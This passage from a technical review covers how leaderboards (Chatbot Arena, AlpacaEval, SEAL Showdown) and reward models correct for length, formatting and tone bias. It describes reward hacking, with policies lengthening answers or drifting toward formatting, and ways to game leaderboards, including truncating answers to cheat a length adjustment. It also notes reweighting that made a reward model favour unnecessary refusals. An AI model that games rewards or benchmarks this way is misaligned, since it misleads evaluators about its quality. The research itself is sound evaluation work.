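|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

In the full model, an answer that is one normalised unit longer than an otherwise equal answer beats it 56% of the time. A one-unit lead in lists raises the win rate by less than one percentage point. Leaving length out of the model more than triples the list coefficient, presumably because longer answers contain more lists.

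The adjustment changed the ranking considerably. Arena ranks allow for statistical uncertainty, so models can tie, and five were tied for sixth place before the adjustment. The table shows how the adjustment affected their ranks and that of Claude 3 Opus.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
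| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus rises eight places when the leaderboard adjusts for formatting alone but two when it adjusts for length alone, although length has by far the largest coefficient. A model's correction is the coefficient multiplied by how far its style differs from its rivals', so Opus probably used unusually little formatting.

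LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational and that unmeasured confounders may remain. Its example is a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better. The list coefficient fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression included length, and the length coefficient might also fall if the regression included completeness or correctness. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

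### AlpacaEval at equal length

AlpacaEval had introduced a length adjustment a few months earlier. Its baseline is GPT-4 Turbo, and a judge model, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that another model's answer is better on each of 805 instructions. The raw score is the average of these probabilities. Dubois and colleagues model the log-odds that model m beats baseline b on instruction x as

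θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x.

The θ's are the two models' general scores. In the length term, d is the difference in length and s is its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens for large values, so a length difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two counts as 0.96. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

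The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted win probability across all instructions, with the length term set to zero. For example, suppose a model has a score gap of −0.4 and a φ of 0.8, and the instruction term is zero. When its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term adds 0.61, which raises its log-odds to 0.21 and its predicted win probability to 55%. At equal length, that probability would be 40%.

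Unlike the Arena, AlpacaEval gives every model its own length coefficient. The researchers estimate the instruction difficulties once, using all the models, and then fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores. Separate coefficients also avoid the assumption that length helps every model equally. But if a model's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, the prediction for answers of equal length is an extrapolation.

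To see whether a developer could still raise a score by making a model wordier, they asked six models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. These are the win rates for three of them.

| Model and type of win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline), raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline), adjusted | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
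| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, adjusted | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, raw | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, adjusted | 15.8% | 19.3% | 22.0% |

The adjustment works very well for the baseline and less well for the others. Claude 2.1 still gains 12 percentage points by switching from concise to detailed answers, compared with 15 before the adjustment. In log-odds, the gain falls proportionally more, from 1.16 to 0.67. Some of the remaining gain may be deserved, because an answer written to be as short as possible can leave out something useful.

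The adjustment also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for an improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07). But the Arena ranking was not adjusted for style at the time, so its scores included any preference the human voters had for longer answers. Better agreement with those scores suggests that the judge model favoured long answers more than people did, but it isn't evidence that the adjusted score measures quality independently of length.

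Length adjustment also creates a new way to cheat. A developer can cut every answer to a few characters, except the ones that are much better than usual and about as long as the baseline's. The short answers lose, but the regression attributes those losses to length, so the predicted win rate at equal length depends on the good answers. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9%.

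They therefore put a small penalty on φ, which brought the adjusted figure down to 12.2%. Penalising a nuisance coefficient normally leaves some of the nuisance effect in the scores. Here that is intended, because the regression then attributes differences to the model before attributing them to length. They report no noticeable effect on honest entries. A simpler method, which averages a model's win rate on prompts where it wrote more than the baseline and on prompts where it wrote less, is far easier to cheat. The same trick gained 40.8 percentage points under that method, compared with 8.5 under theirs.

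### Adding tone and waiting time

Later leaderboards have extended the list of features. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to Chatbot Arena's regression. A language model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. LMArena, now called Arena, took over Chatbot Arena from LMSYS.

Length still had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.238. The tone coefficients ran from −0.043 for negative answers to 0.029 for very positive ones, and emojis had almost no effect (−0.004). Adjusting for all of these lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7's rank.

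The raw win rates look more dramatic, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time. But these rates don't account for the answers' length or which models wrote them, so they don't isolate the effect of tone.

Tone is also hard to separate from content. LMArena's example of a very negative answer responds to a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge. The answer correctly and bluntly says that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. LMArena's example of a negative answer gets a riddle wrong. Adjusting for tone could therefore offset some of the votes that an answer lost for being wrong.

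Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for a different set of features. Users chat with a model of their choice and occasionally pick the better of two answers shown side by side, one from that model and one from a second model. The regression includes a constant for position and a term for the model the user was already talking to, and it adjusts for differences in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time.

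The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right-hand one and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to write long answers, from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat took first.

The Markdown term mattered most for o3, which often answered in plain text. With that adjustment alone, o3 rose from ninth to fifth, which seems reasonable because a developer who uses o3 can ask for formatting. But with all the adjustments together, o3 was ninth again.

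Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but also says that an unmeasured confounder could explain the result. Adjusting for loading time alone dropped Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. But extended thinking takes time, and models using it did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. If longer waits often come with better answers, the adjustment removes credit that these models earned for answer quality.

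### Judges who differ in reliability

Many leaderboards use several judge models and pool their verdicts as if all were equally good. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge k a sensitivity γₖ:

P(i beats j, according to judge k) = σ(γₖ(λᵢ − λⱼ)).

A judge with a γ near zero is almost guessing, while one with a high γ reliably picks the better model even when the difference is small. Doubling every score and halving every γ leaves the model's predictions the same, so the analyst has to fix the scale. Xu and colleagues do this by requiring the γ's to multiply to 1.

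Pooling the verdicts is a problem because a mixture of these curves is not a Bradley-Terry curve. Suppose half the judges have a γ of 2 and the rest are guessing. A score gap of 1 then produces pooled log-odds of 0.80, but a gap of 2 produces only 1.05, when it would be 1.60 under the Bradley-Terry model. Collecting more verdicts doesn't fix this, and in simulations the pooled model's 95% intervals contained the true scores less often as comparisons were added, because the intervals shrank around biased estimates.

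On Chatbot Arena prompts with ten judge models, the new method's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.996, compared with 0.970 for pooling. It placed GPT-4 first, while pooling placed it third. However, GPT-4 led Claude-v1 by only 0.728 to 0.725, with almost identical intervals, so the data don't show which was better.

Xu and colleagues also report slightly narrower intervals with judge sensitivities, with an average width of 0.264 compared with 0.278 without them. But the two methods put the scores on different scales. The best and worst models are 1.31 apart with judge sensitivities and 1.93 apart without, so the intervals with judge sensitivities are wider relative to that distance.

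The method doesn't remove a bias that the judges share. If most of them like long answers, the estimated scores will reward length, and a judge that ignores length will appear less sensitive and receive less weight. To address this, an evaluator could add a length term with a separate coefficient for each judge.

### What the Arena does now

When Arena released the history of its leaderboards, it included versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, but only unadjusted versions for the others, such as images and video. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, labels the style-controlled text ranking of 28 October 2026 the default view.

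Search is an exception. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search leaderboard switched to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in August 2025 because style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat.

In May 2026 the Arena added two terms to its regression to adjust for new biases unrelated to style. It had begun turning a tenth of its one-to-one chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these chats favoured the model on the left, and they favoured a model from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier turns.

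The position term is easy to justify, but the case for the other term is less clear. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found in 2025 that Gemini models won less often later in a conversation, and that the decline was smaller when the previous answer also came from a Gemini model. Models may write better continuations of text that resembles their own. Someone choosing a model for whole conversations would benefit from this advantage and might not want the leaderboard to remove it from the scores.

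Users who disagree with the Arena's choices about what to adjust for can fit their own model. *Arena-Rank*, the open-source program LMArena uses for its leaderboards, fits the Bradley-Terry model with any extra features the user supplies. LMArena has also released 140,000 conversations with votes, token counts and formatting counts. A hospital could, for example, leave length out of the adjustment and add a feature for jargon.

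### Missing features and the shape of the curve

No leaderboard has a feature for everything that might sway a vote. Flattery, confidence and the choice of opening line still affect the scores unless they are correlated with length or formatting. Adding more features doesn't always help, because each one can also remove some real quality differences from the scores, as the tone labels show.

The leaderboards also model the effect of length differently. In Showdown's formula, going from 100 tokens to 200 has the same effect as going from 1,000 to 1,100. In the Arena's formula, the first change has seven times the effect of the second. In all three formulas, each extra word moves the log-odds in the same direction. If voters like longer answers up to a point and dislike them beyond it, a model that writes far too much will lose votes for its length, and the adjustment will lower its score further.

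The effect may also depend on the task, as the Arena found with search. LMArena reports that its style coefficients were fairly stable between April and July 2025, which suggests that voters' habits didn't change much. But stability over time doesn't show that the same coefficient suits both coding questions and requests for poems.

### Developers who aim for the top

Leaderboard scores matter commercially, so developers have a reason to find out what voters like. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known case. The Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and responded by adding the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard separately.

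Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force in April 2026, developers may test several unreleased variants anonymously, and Arena shares conversation data with them. Testing several variants creates a selection effect. If a developer tests five equally good variants, each with a standard error of 8 points, the highest-scoring one will score about 9 points too high on average. Arena marks such scores as preliminary until it has enough post-release votes, which should remove most of this inflation.

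Fresh votes don't help if a developer has learned to please voters in ways the regression doesn't measure. Style control reduces the reward for padding, so the obvious response is to look for something else that voters like. It can also reward brevity too much. With a length coefficient of 0.249, a model whose answers become one unit shorter gains 0.249 from the adjustment. If the shorter answers lower its score with voters by only 0.1, its adjusted score rises by about 0.15. A single developer can exploit this coefficient but can't change it much, because all the models on the Arena share it.

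### When a few votes decide first place

Rankings can also depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Trying every set would take far too long, so their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the ranking. Refitting confirms any change the method finds, but the method may miss others.

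| Data | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 Turbo lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes lifted it above another version of GPT-4 Turbo. An upset has a large influence because a loss pulls down a model's score in proportion to the model's probability of winning. A loss when the model had a 95% chance of winning counts nearly twice as much as a loss in an even match.

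This is a worst case, and removing two votes at random would almost never matter. The result mainly shows that two versions of the same model were nearly tied. The basketball ranking on the same list is more fragile than most of the language-model leaderboards. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions, but it also includes only six models, so its top two may be further apart.

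They also tested the Arena's practice of ranking models by confidence intervals, and found leaderboards where a model that ranked first alone no longer did so after they removed a small share of the votes. These tests used a paired comparison model without style terms. Adding style terms can also change a close ranking. If two language models are 0.01 apart in log-odds and their average response lengths differ by 0.2 normalised units, changing the length coefficient by just over 0.05 is enough to swap them.

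## Can a reward model be trained to leave length and style out of its score?

Unlike a leaderboard, a reward model scores single answers, so any method that removes length from its score needs an extra restriction. Some methods impose it during training, and others correct the reward afterwards.

### How much of the gain was length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of reward training came from longer answers. They trained reward models on three datasets: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on a technical forum (Stack), and synthetic preferences between dialogue replies (RLCD). They then trained a policy against each one with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

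To see what else had improved, they sorted answers from before and after training into 20-token length bands and compared rewards within each band. Improvement within bands accounted for only 2% of the gain in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from moving to longer answers.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens ℓ and a target length L:

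1 − |ℓ/L − 1|.

The table shows how often the resulting answers beat those of the starting policy, according to a panel of judge models.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Training on length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| No training, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The judge models may be biased toward long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141, yet the policy's shorter answers won more often. Training for length, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, apparently also made the answers more descriptive. The learned reward models added little beyond that.

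The annotators preferred longer answers only mildly, choosing them in 56% of the WebGPT comparisons, but the correlation between length and the learned reward was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most training pairs, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, usually favoured the longer answer. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often reduced the WebGPT correlation to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing. Balancing worked well only on Stack, where the policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens and beat the standard policy's 57% of the time.

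Length and style still affect the scores of newer reward models. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one, with each answer written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, the styles match on the Normal split, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style on the Hard split. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter model that was then the best on RewardBench, and it scored 92.8% on Easy and 52.4% on Hard.

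Better data can help a reward model ignore length and style. *Patterning in Practice* reports that one group achieved state-of-the-art robustness to length and formatting after selecting 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. Few developers can afford that much data, so most researchers look for a correction that works with the data they have.

### Training a second scorer and discarding it

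Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, train two networks together and keep one. The main expert m should learn what people want, and the bias expert b should learn their liking for length. The method multiplies the experts' outputs, hence the name "product of experts". Multiplying strengths adds their logarithms, so apart from a normalising step the loss is

−log σ(m(y⁺) − m(y⁻) + b(y⁺) − b(y⁻)).

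If b already accounts for a long answer's win, training pushes m less to learn length. But the loss doesn't prevent b from learning quality or m from learning length. Shen and colleagues therefore handicap the bias expert. It has 560 million parameters compared with the main expert's 7 billion, is trained with a higher learning rate, and receives input with random noise added to each token. They hope it can still detect length but not content.

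This raised one reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness data, from 66.9% to 67.5%, but lowered the correlation between its reward and length only from 0.39 to 0.30. The effect on a policy was larger. Ordinary PPO lengthened Alpaca's answers from an average of 513 to 689, while PPO with the main expert's reward lengthened them to 586. Human judges preferred the new policy to the ordinary one 57% of the time, counting ties as half.

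The bias expert probably learned something about quality too, despite the handicap meant to confine it to length, and the method discards whatever it learned. It correctly predicted 66.6% of the test preferences, less than one percentage point below the main expert. On a closely related dataset, always choosing the longer answer would be right about 58% of the time.

*ODIN* (2024) defines the length part more directly. One network produces two numbers for each answer, a quality score q and a length score g, from two sets of weights on the same internal features. The main part of the loss is again

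−log σ(q(y⁺) − q(y⁻) + g(y⁺) − g(y⁻)).

Training adds a penalty of

|corr(q, ℓ)| − corr(g, ℓ),

where the correlations run over a batch of answers. This pushes q towards zero correlation with length and g towards a perfect one. A further penalty keeps the two sets of weights at right angles, so that the scores draw on different features. The policy then trains on q alone. The restriction is the familiar assumption that quality and length are uncorrelated.

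The data were 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. On test data, the quality score's correlation with length was −0.03, and accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%.

But the quality score still favours longer answers. It agreed with the annotators on 82.4% of the pairs in which they chose the longer answer and on 45.4% of those in which they chose the shorter one. Since the annotators chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs, the quality score must have ranked the longer answer higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model.

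A reward model can favor longer answers even when reward and length have near-zero correlation, because the correlation mixes answers to different prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words with rewards of 1 and 2, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words with rewards of 0.5 and 1.5. Reward and length are uncorrelated over all four answers, yet the longer answer scores 1 higher on both prompts. The level of the reward for each prompt is arbitrary, so training can reduce the correlation by lowering rewards on prompts with long answers, without changing any preference. A penalty on differences within pairs would avoid this.

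Policies trained on ODIN's reward performed well even though the reward kept some preference for length. The researchers trained many policies with two reinforcement learning algorithms and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the starting model's. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best ODIN policies outscored the best policies trained on an ordinary reward, with or without a length penalty. Eight students also preferred ODIN's answers when the policies being compared wrote answers of similar average length.

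### A length term with a fixed coefficient

An analyst can also decide in advance how much length is worth. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, assume that the total reward is quality plus a constant ρ times length. They train with the loss

−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) − ρ(ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻)),

and when they score a pair they subtract ρ times the length difference from the difference in r.

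Subtracting the length term in the loss and again when scoring has no net effect. Suppose an answer that is 200 words longer wins at log-odds of 0.8, and ρ is 0.1 per hundred words, so the length term is 0.2. Training fits the whole expression inside σ, which is the difference in r minus 0.2, to 0.8, so the difference in r becomes 1.0. Scoring then subtracts 0.2 and returns 0.8, the same as an ordinary reward model. If the loss added the length term instead, the difference in r would be 0.6, with the assumed length effect removed. But subtracting 0.2 from an ordinary reward model's 0.8 also gives 0.6, so putting a fixed coefficient inside the likelihood gains nothing in principle. In practice, the term may not cancel completely if training stops early.

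Zhang and colleagues also sample the training pairs so that the longer response wins closer to half the time, which can reduce the bias. They use the resulting reward models to select pairs from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, and report that policies trained on 30% of the data beat policies trained on all of it. That comparison tests the selection as a whole, so it can't show what the length correction contributed.

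### A bias term for each annotator

*BA-DPO* estimates the coefficient instead of fixing it. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs by treating

R(y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

as the reward, so an answer's reward is high if training has made the policy more likely to write it. BA-DPO adds a term from an earlier ranking model for biased evaluators. If a is 1 for an answer with the attribute and 0 otherwise, the loss for a vote by annotator k is

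−log σ(R(y⁺) − R(y⁻) + θₖ(a⁺ − a⁻)).

The term changes how much the policy learns from each vote. When the two responses have equal rewards, DPO gives a vote a weight of 0.5. With θₖ = 1, the weight drops to 0.27 if only the winner has the attribute, and rises to 0.73 if only the loser has it, because the annotator then voted against the bias.

With enough overlap between annotators, the votes identify the differences between their biases but not the average. If Ana's θ is 1.2 and Ben's is 0.4, values of 0.8 and 0 fit equally well, provided the policy's own reward for the attribute rises by 0.4. With β = 0.1, that increase multiplies the policy's odds of writing an answer with the attribute, relative to the same answer without it, by e⁴, or about 55.

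In BA-DPO, the starting point of training determines how often the trained policy's responses have the attribute. Training begins at the reference policy with every θ at zero, and in the experiments the θ's absorbed most of the shared preference, so the trained policy stays near the reference policy's rate for the attribute. A developer can instead choose a target rate.

A test with planted biases shows that the method can work. Sixty simulated annotators voted on answers signed with names that suggested a gender and a race. In a policy with half a billion parameters, DPO raised the probability of a woman's name from 0.50 to 0.96, while BA-DPO with one shared bias term per attribute raised it only to 0.55. The correction was weaker for race, where a third of the annotators had the opposite bias. Their votes partly offset the others', so the fitted term was smaller than the average bias.

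For length, the researchers used MultiPref, which has 30,847 judgments from 227 real annotators. They also measured a gap, defined as the policy's accuracy on new pairs in which one answer is much longer minus its accuracy on other pairs. A policy that shares the annotators' preference for longer answers will have a positive gap. These are the results for the smaller policy.

| Policy | Average tokens | Gap |
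|---|---|---|
| Reference | 289 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 |
| BA-DPO, one shared length term | 341 | 0.019 |
| DPO with a fixed length penalty | 311 | −0.040 |

BA-DPO removes about half of the added length. Some of the rest may be useful content. Some may also remain because the attribute counts an answer as long only if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer in the pair, so a 40% increase in length gets no correction. A gap of zero isn't a perfect target, because pairs with very different lengths may be easier or harder to judge for other reasons.

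### Subtracting a fitted length curve

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) correct a reward model's output without changing the model. They collect a large set of answers with their rewards and estimate the average reward at each length using local regression, which fits a separate line around each length and gives the most weight to answers closest to that length. They then subtract from each reward the estimated average for answers of that length.

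In the example below, the curve passes through 1.0 at 100 words, 1.6 at 200, and 1.8 at 300 and 400. Two answers to one prompt have these rewards.

| Answer | Words | Reward | Curve at that length | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 300 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

Before the correction, B leads by 0.6, giving it a 65% chance of winning. Afterwards, A leads by 0.2 and has a 55% chance. The reversal depends on the shape of the curve. The straight line that best fits the four points rises by 0.26 per hundred words, so a linear correction would subtract 0.52 from B's lead and leave B ahead by 0.08.

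Subtracting the curve is right only if the whole curve is bias. Huang and colleagues assume it is, which requires responses of any two lengths to have the same true quality on average.

The method corrects 300,000 rewards in 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, it reduced the average absolute rank correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02. Combined with a fixed length penalty, it raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points.

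*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* builds a similar curve into training. It starts with an ordinary reward model. A small network that takes only an answer's length as input then learns a curve that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. Next, the reward model trains on the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus the absolute correlation between its reward and that curve. The two networks take turns training, eight steps at a time, so the curve can adjust if the reward starts to depend on length in a new way.

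This restriction is stronger than ODIN's because a curve can also fit a reward that rises with length and then falls. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, sometimes dipping slightly, so a linear penalty would have overcorrected the longest answers.

### Editing the network or reweighting its data

Shinoda and colleagues try to remove several style attributes at once from a trained reward model. They measure how strongly each neuron's activation correlates with five attributes: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and word overlap between the answer and the prompt. They then fix the most strongly correlated neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median activations for every answer. They assume that these neurons carry information about style but little about quality.

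*Patterning in Practice* changes how much weight each training pair gets. To choose the weights, it samples many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and measures how their losses on training pairs vary with their losses on RM-Bench. If copies that do better on a particular pair also do better on RM-Bench's Hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve performance on Hard. The paper calls these responses to reweighting susceptibilities. It uses them to solve for weights that should lower the loss on Hard and raise it on Easy, then retrains the reward model. In the main experiment, it swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the pairs that received negative weights, about 5% of the total.

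Here RM-Bench supplies the information that votes lack, because its labels mark correctness while the style varies. But RM-Bench is also the main test, so some of the improvement on it is to be expected. RewardBench 2 is a more independent test, although the researchers consulted it when choosing their settings. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 77.4% to 76.0%.

### When the longer answer is better

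A correction can penalise useful length, leave another bias in place, or stop working when a policy is trained against it. The studies tested for these failures to different degrees.

| Method | Accuracy when the longer or more elaborate answer is better | Attributes other than length | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | Not separated | None | PPO |
| ODIN | Yes | None | Two reinforcement learning algorithms |
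| BA-DPO | Only through the gap | Formatting, names | DPO |
| Local regression | Yes, by Shinoda and colleagues | Formatting, corrected separately | DPO |
| Fitted curve | Yes | None | Best of eight answers, DPO |
| Editing neurons | Yes | Four | DPO |
| Reweighting pairs | Yes | Formatting, together with length | None |

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* splits its test pairs by whether annotators preferred the longer or the shorter answer. The fitted curve lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% on the first group and raised it from 56.9% to 65.7% on the second. The paper argues that the drop isn't a loss of ability, because a model that always chose the longer answer would score 100% on the first group. That is a fair point, but annotators must have preferred some of those longer answers because they were better.

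RM-Bench is a better test because its labels mark correctness. The first four rows below come from Shinoda and colleagues, who started with the reward model FsfairX. The other rows come from *Patterning in Practice*, which trained its own reward model.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| With a fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
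| With local regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| With edited neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Reweighted by split | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| Reweighted by split and subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% |

Local regression reverses the bias. FsfairX now does 20 points worse when the correct answer is the more elaborate one, though its accuracy barely changes when the answers match in style. This is possibly because the curve pools answers to different prompts. If answers to prompts that call for length also tend to receive high rewards, the curve will overstate the effect of length within a prompt, and the correction will subtract too much.

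Editing neurons avoids the trade-off on this model mainly by changing very little. Shinoda and colleagues' other reward model did slightly better. It gained 1.9 points on Hard and lost 0.5 on Easy, but its Hard score was still below 48%.

The clearest harm comes from reweighting. RM-Bench includes safety prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse, and the correct answer is usually much longer than the refusal. Reweighting lowered accuracy on the Easy version of these prompts from 96.3% to 52.2%. It also lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 75.4% on the Normal version, where the styles match, so the reward model had come to favour refusals more in general. *Patterning in Practice* traced much of the damage to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Reweighting treated these pairs as examples of length bias, but they also taught the reward model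 that an unnecessary refusal is a bad answer.

Choosing targets separately for each subject reduced the overall loss on Easy from 14.0 points to 5.6, but increased the loss on RewardBench 2 from 1.4 points to 4.3.

### Does the bias move to another attribute?

Length, lists and bold text tend to occur together, so correcting a reward model's bias toward one can also weaken its bias toward the others. When Shinoda and colleagues used local regression to correct FsfairX for length, its accuracy rose from 71% to 78% on pairs where the better answer had fewer exclamation marks, and from 76% to 87% on pairs where it had fewer paragraphs. On their other reward model, the same correction left accuracy on the exclamation mark pairs unchanged and lowered it by three points on the paragraph pairs, so the benefit isn't reliable.

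These tests use fixed answers, but a policy in training can shift toward whatever still earns a reward. In BA-DPO's experiments, for example, training with a strong length penalty cut the smaller policy's answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown formatting to 70%. The share was 58% in the reference policy and 62% under ordinary DPO, after allowing for differences in length. At the weaker penalty shown earlier, the formatting rate was close to DPO's.

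Including formatting as a separate attribute in BA-DPO reduced the smaller policy's formatting gap from 0.066 to 0.004. But the method corrects only for attributes that the developer names. In the experiment with signed answers, naming only one of the two biased attributes removed part of the bias in that attribute and left the bias in the other.

### Training a policy on the corrected reward

Shinoda and colleagues used each version of FsfairX to choose the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. They then trained Llama 3 8B on each set of pairs with DPO and tested the policies on AlpacaEval.

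| Reward used to choose answers | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.1% | 32.1% | 1,968 |
| FsfairX | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| With a fixed length penalty | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| With local regression | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 |
| With edited neurons | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

The length corrections stop the trained policy from writing longer answers than before. Whether its answers are better depends on the measure. The length penalty and local regression raise the adjusted win rate and lower the raw one. Editing neurons raises both, but the answers are almost as long as without it, so shorter answers can't explain the improvement.

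The plain length penalty had the highest length-adjusted win rate in all four combinations of policy and reward model that Shinoda and colleagues tried. The more elaborate corrections may estimate the bias better, but this is hard to tell from a measure that also adjusts for length.

The results for the fitted curve are more convincing because raw win rates improved too. With Qwen2.5 7B as the policy, answers averaged 174 tokens after DPO on the corrected reward's choices, compared with 254 after DPO on an ordinary reward's choices. The raw win rate against the starting policy rose from 61.7% to 67.3%, and the adjusted win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. A judge model biased toward long answers would have lowered the raw win rate.

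All of these DPO experiments train on a fixed set of answers, so they don't test whether the policy can find weaknesses in the corrected reward. Reinforcement learning does, but only the product of experts and ODIN were tested that way. ODIN notes that the relation between reward and length can keep changing during such training because the policy's answers change. A curve fitted to 100-word answers is therefore unreliable for 500-word ones.

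A developer could refit the curve to the policy's latest answers during training, but subtracting each new curve would also remove any improvement that came from adding useful content.

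## What do ties and presentation order add to reward learning?

The corrections for reward models all start from pairs in which one answer is marked as preferred, but in many of those pairs the annotator may have had almost no preference. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give an example from the HH-RLHF data in which a user wants an outdoor running routine. The chosen answer asks what kind of running interests the user, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Ten reward models trained on these data scored the two answers only 0.003 apart on average.

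### Forcing a choice between near-equal answers

Suppose a short answer is slightly better than a long one, and 100 annotators compare them. If they can declare a tie, 29 choose the short answer, 21 choose the long one and 50 have no preference. Without a tie option, the result depends on how those 50 choose.

| What happens to the 50 ties | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer discards them | 29 | 21 |
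| Annotators choose at random | 54 | 46 |
| 60% of them choose the long answer | 49 | 51 |

A slight preference for length among people who see no difference in quality is enough to reverse the majority. A reward model trained on many pairs like this one will learn to score the longer answer slightly higher.

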